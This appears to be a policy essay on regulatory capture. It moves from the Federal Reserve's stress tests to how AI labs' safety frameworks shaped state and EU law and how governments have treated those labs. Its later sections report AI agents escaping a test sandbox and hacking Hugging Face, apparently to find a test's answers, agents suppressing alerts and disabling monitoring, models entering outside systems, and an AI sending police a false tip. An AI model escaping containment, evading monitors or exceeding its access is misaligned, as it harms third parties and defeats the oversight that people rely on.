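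Barr calculated that the proposed changes to three models would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The Federal Reserve expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last because the revenue model would use the industry's own estimates of some income and expenses, which would bring back the temptation that internal models had created. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve asked for comments on a revised model of this income, so the question was still open.

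Secrecy never gave complete protection, since banks could already predict many of the results. It also makes it harder for a bank that fails to see why, whereas a student who fails can usually see the marked paper, which Barr's exam analogy overlooks. But he is right that publishing the models is hard to undo, because banks will still know what was published even if the Federal Reserve later changes it.

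### What the supervisors kept, and how the banks got back in

Of the evidence that Carpenter and Moss require to show regulatory capture, the industry's action is well documented, but the shift in policy is less certain. The Federal Reserve had promised not to materially change overall capital requirements, which provides a rough baseline, and outsiders will be able to compare the new buffers with the old ones. Disclosure also serves the public interest, because it lets people read and challenge the rules.

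Supervisors kept a real gain from running the test themselves, even after the lawsuit. The Federal Reserve still chooses the models, runs them and decides which comments to accept, so banks have not regained the control they had with internal models. A bank that disagrees has to argue in public, where its competitors and critics can answer.

The banks gained a regular role in revising the test. To get it, they needed lawyers, economists and a legal argument that became stronger once the score set a binding requirement, but they didn't need to have built good risk systems before 2009. In February 2026 their associations asked for finer categories of loans, more credit for hedges and firmer limits on the Federal Reserve's discretion, according to the Financial Services Forum's summary of their letter.

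One solution is to keep a separate test with no automatic consequences. The Federal Reserve said in 2024 that it would continue an exploratory analysis of other risks, which doesn't affect any bank's capital requirement. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, would go further and stop using the stress test to set capital requirements. Supervisors would instead use it to find weaknesses, challenge banks' assumptions and make them fix problems, much as they did with Citigroup.

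Government testers of AI models may face the same choice. They can keep their test questions secret fairly easily while developers take part voluntarily and the scores have no legal consequences. If a law blocked a model's release because it failed a secret test, the developer would have much the same complaint as the banks. But publishing the questions would let every developer train its models to pass.

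## How much of AI law came from the labs' own safety frameworks?

Three American states have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, and the European Union expects much the same under its AI Act. Labs and outside researchers developed these frameworks before any law required them, so the laws' central requirement came from their work. Legislators added reporting deadlines, fines and, in Illinois, a mandatory audit. They also dropped several stricter requirements that the industry had opposed.

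### The first frameworks

In 2023 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed that labs adopt "responsible scaling policies". A lab would decide in advance which capabilities would make a model too dangerous for its current safeguards. It would test for them and, if a model had them, hold back until it had better safeguards. Anthropic (2023) released the first such policy that September. The policy describes good risk governance as "exportable", so Anthropic seems to have intended it partly to influence others.

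OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both set levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, at which the lab would need stronger protections.

Also in May 2024, leading developers promised at a summit in Seoul to follow the same approach. Twenty companies signed, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. They pledged to withhold any model whose risks they judged unacceptable, but faced no penalty for breaking the pledge. CSIS thinks governments probably negotiated the text with the companies in the weeks before the summit, which would help explain why it required so little of them.

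### A bill that went further

In 2024, California's legislators tried to go well beyond the labs' frameworks. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to have a safety framework and the ability to shut a model down completely. It would also have required companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers were. CSIS reports that, in experts' view, even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome.

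OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". Later state laws also cover only the largest developers, so this objection doesn't explain why those laws left out the shutdown duty. CSIS attributes the omission mainly to opposition from companies and others.

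Newsom also commissioned a report on what California should do instead. Its authors recommended transparency, third-party evaluation and protection for whistleblowers in June 2025.

### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Legislators left the details to a Code of Practice, which appeared in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that refuses, as Meta did, must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security, according to METR, which compared the Code with the state laws in July 2026.

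Signatories to the Code have to write a safety framework, follow it and share it with the EU AI Office, which closely resembles what the labs already did. Other parts of the Code go beyond that. Outside evaluators should test each new frontier model, and the Code recommends giving them at least 20 working days. Signatories must protect their models against non-government thieves and their own staff. They must also plan for a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's control.

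Companies argued that compulsory outside testing went beyond the AI Act. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Code's working group on reducing technical risks, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The requirement survived, but a developer can skip outside testing if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough or if it can't find suitable experts.

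Critics also objected to the drafting process. The European Commission invited model developers to separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting, on the grounds that the Code would apply mainly to them. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that this gave the companies privileged access. The Commission's reason is sensible, since drafters need to know which tests a lab can run. But separate meetings also let a company raise objections when no other group is there to answer them.

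OpenAI writes in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* that it "contributed to and endorsed" the Code. The companies didn't get everything they wanted from their access. Under the Code, they still have to let outsiders test their models, which none of the three American state laws requires.

### What the states passed

California tried again in 2025 with Senate Bill 53. Its sponsors were three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026.

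In *California SB 53* (2025, AGORA's copy), the legislators found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks". They made reporting compulsory because not all developers reported enough. This is very direct evidence that the labs influenced standards, since the legislators themselves recorded where the law's main idea came from. It also fits Denicolò's prediction that voluntary action can lead to a mandate instead of preventing one.

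Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York soon used it as one. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that legislators amend it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

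The March 2026 amendments replaced most of New York's act with California's wording. The State Senate's text repeats California's finding about the labs' voluntary frameworks almost word for word. The act takes effect in January 2027.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also borrows heavily from California's but adds an annual audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit requirement the first in the country. The audit and framework duties begin in January 2028.

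In all three laws, most duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The table compares the laws with the EU Code and with what labs promise in their own documents. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| | Labs' frameworks | EU Code | California | New York and Illinois | Main origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control; OpenAI adds manipulation | The same four | CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and serious crimes by AI acting alone | Same as California | Labs, with legal definitions by legislators |
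| Capability thresholds | Each lab sets its own | Each signatory sets its own and justifies the remaining risk | Each developer sets and publishes its own | Same as California | Labs |
| Outside testing | OpenAI "may" use it | Compulsory for new frontier models, with exceptions | Developers describe how they use it | Same as California | Compulsory part: EU drafters |
| Security of model weights | Encryption, access limits and monitoring at OpenAI | Must at least stop insiders and non-state attackers | Developers describe their own practices | Same as California | Labs; EU drafters set a minimum |
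| Incident reports | OpenAI reports what laws and its other pledges require | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Legislators and EU drafters |
| Audit of compliance | OpenAI reviews its own framework yearly | No annual outside audit | None | Illinois only, every year from 2028 | Legislators |
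| Penalties | None | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Legislators |

The labs have the most influence on what developers should document and the least on what happens when something goes wrong, since a company has little reason to propose fines for itself.

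### What legislators gave up

The final laws leave out much of what legislators first proposed.

| Duty | Where it appeared | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down completely | SB 1047 | Absent from all three state laws |
| Customer checks by companies that rent out computing power | SB 1047 | Absent from all three state laws |
| Ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Original RAISE Act | New York removed it in March 2026 |
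| Compulsory check by an outside body | Original RAISE Act and a July 2025 draft of SB 53 | Both states removed it; Illinois passed its own version |
| Fines of up to $10 million, then $30 million | Original RAISE Act | New York cut them to $1 million and $3 million |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | SB 1047, SB 53 and the original RAISE Act | New York removed it; California and Illinois have it |

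New York's amendments to its frontier AI law, detailed in Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), give critics the strongest case here for regulatory capture. The legislature passed the original act and the governor signed it, which comes close to the standard Carpenter suggested for the public interest. The amendments clearly weakened that act, and CSIS describes fierce opposition to its audit.

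Industry pressure probably contributed to New York's amendments, but nothing so far shows how much. Hochul gave a different reason for them, and matching California's rules saves developers the expense of following two sets. The legislature also approved the amendments, so the amended law has as good a claim to represent the public as the original bill. Matching California can't explain why New York removed its whistleblower section, because California has one, but New York's general whistleblower law may have made the section look unnecessary.

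Legislators are already taking up audits again, and on this issue, at least, some have gone beyond what labs had built for themselves. In May 2026 Senator Andrew Gounardes, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, introduced a New York bill on third-party verification (Smith Moses, 2026). California legislators created a register of AI auditors and a process for writing auditing standards, and Virginia legislators ordered a study of how to license auditors (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

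### Whose ideas were they?

When a law and a company's framework use similar wording, it can be because the company copied the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its current document for legal purposes, defines severe harm partly as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. Those numbers closely follow SB 53, so here the company copied the law. Anyone who compared the two documents without checking their dates could wrongly conclude that the law copied the company.

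Some important parts of the laws came from neither the labs nor state legislators. All three states count a model as "frontier" if its developer used more than 10^26 calculations to train it. That threshold comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

People outside the labs also helped shape the labs' frameworks. OpenAI credits METR with first proposing the approach. CSIS argues that laws and company policies developed together because the same small group of people worked on both. Bengio supported SB 1047 before he helped lead the drafting of the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, co-wrote the report that Newsom commissioned and was a vice-chair of a working group on the Code.

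People also move between the institutions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting SB 53 into practice, lists one contributor who now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at the California office that receives incident reports. This doesn't show that anyone acted improperly, but if everyone involved already agrees on what a safety framework looks like, they may not think hard about alternatives.

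Anthropic also tried to influence legislation directly by publishing a model law in 2025, while states were debating their bills. The proposal would have required large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each model, and penalized labs that lied about complying or retaliated against whistleblowers. SB 53 does all of these things. It also covers the security of model weights, which CSIS was surprised to find missing from Anthropic's proposal. Legislators had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, so Anthropic's proposal probably reinforced ideas that were already circulating.

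Basing a law on existing practice makes compliance realistic, but the practice may not be very good. CSIS cites a rating by the group SaferAI in which the best company scored 34 per cent for risk management maturity. The Future of Life Institute found that only three of seven firms reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. A law that requires every large developer to do what the leading ones already do would mostly improve the laggards' practices and might barely affect the leaders.

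### Who lobbied for what

OpenAI's public position on AI regulation has shifted several times. In 2023 it called for governments to license powerful models. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, but in 2026 it supported the Illinois bill, which requires the audit that companies had opposed elsewhere. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee that matching laws in Illinois, California and New York could create "a de facto national direction of travel" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

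Anthropic endorsed SB 53, writing that the bill "would formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other labs already followed. It gave its own scaling policy and its reports on new models as examples. It also supported the Illinois bill and sent representatives to the signing. TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected to the Illinois bill's audit, arguing that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. That objection would be fair if the auditors had to judge whether a model is safe, but they will mainly check whether a developer followed its own procedures.

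Both labs could have been trying to burden their competitors, since they already had most of what the laws require. The $500 million revenue threshold and the exemption for smaller developers in Anthropic's model law count against this. But the laws do burden large competitors that had built less oversight, so the labs could still have had this motive toward other leading firms.

A more convincing explanation is that the labs wanted one set of rules close to their existing practice. Both preferred a federal law to separate state ones. In June 2026 two members of Congress released a draft that combined the main duties in state laws with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would also have moved toward a single set of rules. A developer with a suitable safety protocol could have met one of the bill's requirements by accepting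 the EU's safety rules or by signing a certain kind of agreement with a federal agency.

### When a promise becomes a legal duty

Before 2026 a lab that broke its own safety framework risked bad publicity. Under SB 53 a large developer must write, implement and comply with its framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York and Illinois adopted the same approach. Making the frameworks legally binding was the most important step legislators took, because it lets a state enforce safety rules it couldn't have written itself.

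SB 53 also gives labs a reason to promise less. It lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, outside testing and security, but doesn't set a standard for most of them. A developer can promise that outsiders will test every model, or say only that it may consult them.

Suppose a lab releases ten models a year and expects to miss its own testing schedule for two of them. If its framework promises 20 days of outside testing for every model, it risks up to $2 million a year in fines. The lab could run exactly the same tests and avoid that risk by promising only to consider outside testing.

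The fines alone are unlikely to deter companies this large. A one-million-dollar fine is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any developer above the threshold, and some might rather pay than delay an important release. A court ruling that a lab had broken its own safety rules could hurt the company more, by driving away customers or strengthening lawsuits over an accident.

SB 53 also lets a lab change its framework, and even drop commitments from it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic welcomed the law because commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" any more, and the publication requirement does prevent that.

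### Have the labs promised less since 2025?

If the threat of fines makes labs cautious, they will probably keep their more ambitious promises out of the document the state can enforce. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made this possible by splitting their frameworks in two.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and the EU, and said its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

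Separating a lab's voluntary policy from its legal framework may limit what a state can enforce, because a lab that ignored the policy could argue that it hadn't broken the framework. The lab could still be liable under SB 53, which also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

OpenAI's legal document is vague in places. The company "may" ask outside experts for help, and it describes its method for assessing manipulation as exploratory. But it also makes one firm promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce them enough.

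New York removed a similar rule from its law, and California's law has none, so OpenAI's promise partly restores what legislators left out. Under that promise, though, OpenAI decides which risks are acceptable. The attorney general would have a strong case if the company released a model it had judged too dangerous, but a much weaker one if it had merely underestimated the danger.

The clearest retreat was in a voluntary document, Anthropic's scaling policy. An earlier version committed the company to reduce the risks of its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did, but a new version in February 2026 dropped this commitment. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says Anthropic "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.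 It describes the goals in the company's new safety roadmap as "not hard commitments".

Anthropic says it made the change because, if one careful lab pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law, when it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

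Competition is a more likely explanation for these changes than fear of fines. OpenAI's change came before the law, and Anthropic changed a policy it had deliberately kept separate from its legal duties. Still, Anthropic made its change less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and its lawyers may have worried that a court would treat the voluntary policy as binding too.

Not all of the revisions weakened the frameworks. In its new policy, Anthropic introduced regular reports on its models' overall risk, which it aims to have outsiders review. OpenAI removed persuasion from the main risks in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but the EU Code pushed it to cover the topic again. Its legal document now includes manipulation, one of the Code's four risks, though the commitments on it are thin.

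The incentive to promise less will grow in Illinois in 2028, when auditors start comparing each lab's conduct with its promises and labs must publish a summary of the findings. A lab with an ambitious framework could get a worse report than a less careful lab with a modest one. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the law, told Dougherty that a lab could do everything in its framework and still release a risky model.

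New York may be able to reduce labs' incentive to publish vague safety frameworks. Its law requires developers to describe their approach "in detail", and its Department of Financial Services can write further rules on what they must report or publish. If the department required specific thresholds and testing schedules, a vague framework would no longer be the safest one for a lab to publish.

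## Have labs that built oversight early been treated better?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both come into conflict with governments, though they should have had the easiest time if building oversight early earned supervisory relief. They published the first two safety frameworks, and in August 2024 they became the first labs to agree to let a US government body test their models. By December 2026, Anthropic had fought the Defense Department in court, California was suing OpenAI, and the European Commission was reportedly investigating both companies.

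The other leading developers published their frameworks later. Google DeepMind released its framework in May 2024. Meta and xAI waited until February 2025, the deadline all five labs had accepted at the Seoul summit. xAI released only a draft then and finalised it that August.

These dates are a rough measure of which labs built oversight early. OpenAI and Anthropic let outside evaluators test models in early 2023, before either had a framework. Meta let anyone download most of its models, so outsiders could test them without permission, but only after release. A lab's staff may also not have done what the lab promised in its framework.

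### What Europe offered for a signature

The EU has made the most explicit offer of lighter supervision. When its Code of Practice appeared in July 2025, the European Commission told developers that signing would mean less paperwork and more legal certainty. It added in its guidelines that the AI Office would focus on whether signatories followed the Code, and that the Commission could count their commitments in their favour when setting fines. In the first year, the office would not treat a signatory as in breach if it was carrying out the Code in good faith but hadn't finished.

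Developers that refused might get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the office would know less about them. Carpenter gives a similar explanation for why familiar drug companies get quicker decisions.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code. Meta refused, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised other parts as harmful to innovation.

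The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes supervision until then as "very cooperative". Mätzler presents this as the general approach to developers, not as a reward for particular ones.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said only some developers of the most advanced models had received the safety questions, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with others (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The questions covered how labs stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use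 after release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

Virkkunen's remark is the best evidence so far that a good relationship with the AI Office spares a lab some scrutiny. But she didn't name the labs that got the questions or those that didn't. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients and notes that the Commission has not published the full list. If that is right, the three labs that built oversight earliest and signed the whole Code all got requests. It is not publicly known whether Meta got a longer list of questions, as the guidelines implied it might, or none at all.

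Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both labs had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Volunteering the documents may have delayed those requests, but it didn't prevent them.

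An information request is a mild measure, near the bottom of an enforcement pyramid like the one Ayres and Braithwaite propose. A lab that ignores the request gets a second one, and only then risks a fine for not answering. The Commission can also evaluate models itself, order a lab to take specific measures and, as a last resort, fine it. Asking the most advanced labs first could simply reflect where the Commission thinks the risk is.

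OpenAI had also given the AI Office a reason to rely less on the company's word. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software code. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report about this incident, as the AI Act required.

Signing the Code may even have made a lab easier to pursue. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and the agents that caused the trouble were running in tests. The Commission says the Act's duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares there was no clear consensus on this. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin,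 suggested checking whether labs were keeping their commitments under the Code, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident. The AI Office could cite those commitments against OpenAI and Anthropic, but not against Meta, which never signed the Code.

The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers arrived, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Divided equally among the five labs compared here, that would be about seven people each, with nobody left for the rest of the industry. A unit that small has a practical reason to rely on labs that keep good records, so supervisory relief could still develop as the unit settles into its work.

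### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could break into computer systems. It ran them as agents, which use software tools and work with little human direction, in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

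According to California's account of the attack, reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets.

OpenAI had published its safety framework two and a half years earlier, but it has said it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. The agents escaped during a test for a dangerous capability, which was itself part of OpenAI's oversight infrastructure.

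California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its first page, neither written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, and Bonta argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger anyone whose computer is connected to the internet.

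OpenAI's safety assurances are central to the case. Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes, and that these statements "were misleading to both OpenAI's customers and the public". He also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies by continuing tests after signs that its safeguards were too weak. He claims that in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored evidence that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' systems.

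Other statements by OpenAI help Bonta argue that the company knew the danger. It had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so it can't easily claim that nobody could have foreseen one. According to Boone, the lawsuit also cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, and its later research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI published both after the attack, when it was trying to show that it took the problem seriously.

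If OpenAI had promised nothing, the claim that it misled people would be much weaker. The nuisance claim wouldn't change, because it concerns what the tests could do to other people's computers. So a lab can't avoid this kind of lawsuit by keeping quiet, though it could avoid part of it by promising only what it does.

The dispute over the investigation concerns whether OpenAI cooperated. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later. OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says it provided little more than material already public, blog posts he calls self-serving, and several dozen partly redacted messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents'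 summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) treats this alleged obstruction as one of the main accusations.

In a statement quoted by Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified. It said it had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

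Both accounts could be partly true. A company can publish a great deal about the incidents it chooses to discuss and still withhold the records an investigator asks for. As in Carpenter's model of drug review, records help a company only if the regulator has seen them. Bonta complains that he has not seen enough, but no court has yet ruled on whether he is right.

The lawsuit seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the total would be $400,000. Courts have sometimes counted each person misled as a violation instead, and a million people would bring the total to $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates. Court supervision of OpenAI's tests could be more burdensome than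 any of the new state laws on frontier AI.

OpenAI's claim that it was singled out has some basis. Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing credentials. One of Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. But OpenAI's incidents, which included an attack by hundreds of agents and more than 80 losses of control, may be serious enough to explain why California started with OpenAI.

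Florida sued OpenAI before California did. In June 2026, its Attorney General sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm to ChatGPT's users. That lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI's assurances of safety were false, but it concerns self-harm, violence and children's data rather than escaped agents.

### Washington's changing treatment of Anthropic

The testing agreements of August 2024 gave the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their release. The labs got expert testing in return. In 2025, CAISI's staff found security flaws in one of OpenAI's agents that could have let an attacker take control of it, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. This cooperation didn't bring the labs lighter supervision, which CAISI had no power to grant.

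The early agreements also brought no lasting advantage in access to officials. In May 2026 CAISI signed similar ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, even though xAI had published its first complete framework almost two years after Anthropic. The Defense Department had also drawn no obvious distinction between labs in July 2025, when it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

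Anthropic's relations with the White House were already getting worse. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported California's SB 53 partly because the law exempted smaller developers.

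Sacks's charge meets only part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Anthropic campaigned openly for the law, which shows intent and action. But Sacks didn't show that the law moved policy away from the public interest, and the exemption makes his claim about start-ups hard to sustain. The accusation is still evidence that supporting a mandate based on its own practices counted against Anthropic in Washington, even though it might have earned the company goodwill in Sacramento.

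In February 2026, the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on the military using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same day as Trump's order.

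Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public statements. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation made under a different law.

This was the harshest treatment the federal government had given any of the five labs, and the lab it targeted had the oldest safety framework. But the dispute was over what a customer could do with the models, and had little to do with tests, audits or reporting. A lab with no oversight infrastructure could have set the same two limits. The case shows that a record of careful testing doesn't protect a company in a political fight, but it isn't evidence that the record caused the fight.

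Access to new models caused more friction that summer. Anthropic shut off some models completely, saying it could not reliably comply with a restriction on foreign nationals, and OpenAI confined a limited release of a new model to the United States, according to AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026).

In October Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false tip about a homicide to the police in Philadelphia and had interacted improperly with government websites. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which had presided over a voluntary accord only weeks earlier, responded that AI companies must report security incidents and repair any harm. It warned that this process "is not optional" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*).

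The task force addressed this warning to AI companies in general, so one early builder's disclosure led officials to demand disclosure from its competitors too. This is roughly what Denicolò's model of early action would predict. But the demand probably isn't a mandate in the sense used here, because the task force attached no penalty to it.

### Explanations other than timing

Labs that built oversight late have also had trouble with governments. In January 2026 Bonta ordered xAI to stop its Grok chatbot from producing sexual images of real people without their consent, and the European Commission opened an investigation under a separate law on online platforms. Texas had begun investigating Meta's chatbots in the summer of 2025.

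| Lab | First safety framework | EU Code of Practice | Some actions by governments since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Signed | Federal agencies told to stop using its products; reported EU investigation |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Signed | Lawsuits by California and Florida; reported EU investigation |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Signed | Reported EU request for information |
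| Meta | February 2025 | Refused | Texas investigation of its chatbots |
| xAI | February 2025, as a draft | Signed one chapter | California order and EU investigation over sexual images |

A reader who counted only the most serious actions might conclude that building early made things worse. There are several better explanations.

Politics clearly matters in Anthropic's case. The company had an agreement with a government testing body under President Biden and was excluded from federal work under President Trump, though its approach to testing changed much less than the government did. VandeHei and Allen note that the Trump administration and its allies deeply distrust effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which Anthropic has roots. Politics explains less about OpenAI's treatment, since attorneys general from both parties have sued it, a Democrat in California and a Republican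 in Florida.

Regulators also respond to a lab's size and type of business, regardless of when it published its framework. ChatGPT has an enormous number of users, which gives state attorneys general more people to protect and more complaints to investigate. xAI and Meta run social networks, so their models cause problems that wouldn't arise at Anthropic.

The labs also had different incidents, some of which came from the testing itself. OpenAI's and Google's models broke into other companies' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, which a less careful lab might never have run. Such a lab would have had fewer escapes during tests, but it would also have known less about what its models could do after release, so its lower count would not show that it was safer.

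Disclosure creates a similar problem. Suppose one lab has 40 incidents a year and detects and reports 80 per cent of them, while another has 80 incidents and reports 10 per cent. Regulators will hear about 32 incidents at the first lab and eight at the second, so the first will look four times as dangerous even though it had half as many incidents. American environmental regulators partly solved this by reducing penalties for plants that reported their own violations. No government dealing with frontier AI has made labs such a clear offer, though the EU has made a general promise to consider Code commitments when it sets fines.

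This makes disclosure risky, but concealment is risky too. Bonta emphasizes the gap between the 27 incidents OpenAI disclosed and the more than 80 it later admitted to. Had OpenAI published all of them in September, he would have had more incidents to cite but less reason to accuse the company of hiding them.

Five labs are too few to separate these explanations statistically. Suppose governments had taken serious action against exactly two of the five, Anthropic and OpenAI. There are ten ways to choose two labs from five, so that pair would come up by chance one time in ten. Researchers usually want a probability below one in twenty before they take a pattern seriously. No division of five labs into two groups can meet that standard, even if it matches the outcome perfectly.

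Three years is also a short time, and for most of it no regulator had the power to punish a lab for poor oversight. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and the Commission's powers in August. The studies of American factories followed facilities for several years after they joined a programme, and some of the inspection relief took two years to appear.

The cases of Anthropic and OpenAI show that building oversight early doesn't guarantee a lab good treatment, even from governments that had worked closely with it. These cases don't rule out a smaller benefit. If OpenAI had never published a safety framework, California might have sued it sooner or asked the court for more.

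Europe may offer a better comparison. Google signed the whole Code and Meta refused, but according to Soares and Huxiu, models from both companies entered outside systems during tests in 2026. If the AI Office published how many requests it sent to each company and what it did about the answers, outsiders could begin to see whether companies that sign get what the Commission promised.

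## Is the move to AI self-regulation in 2026 cooperation or capture?

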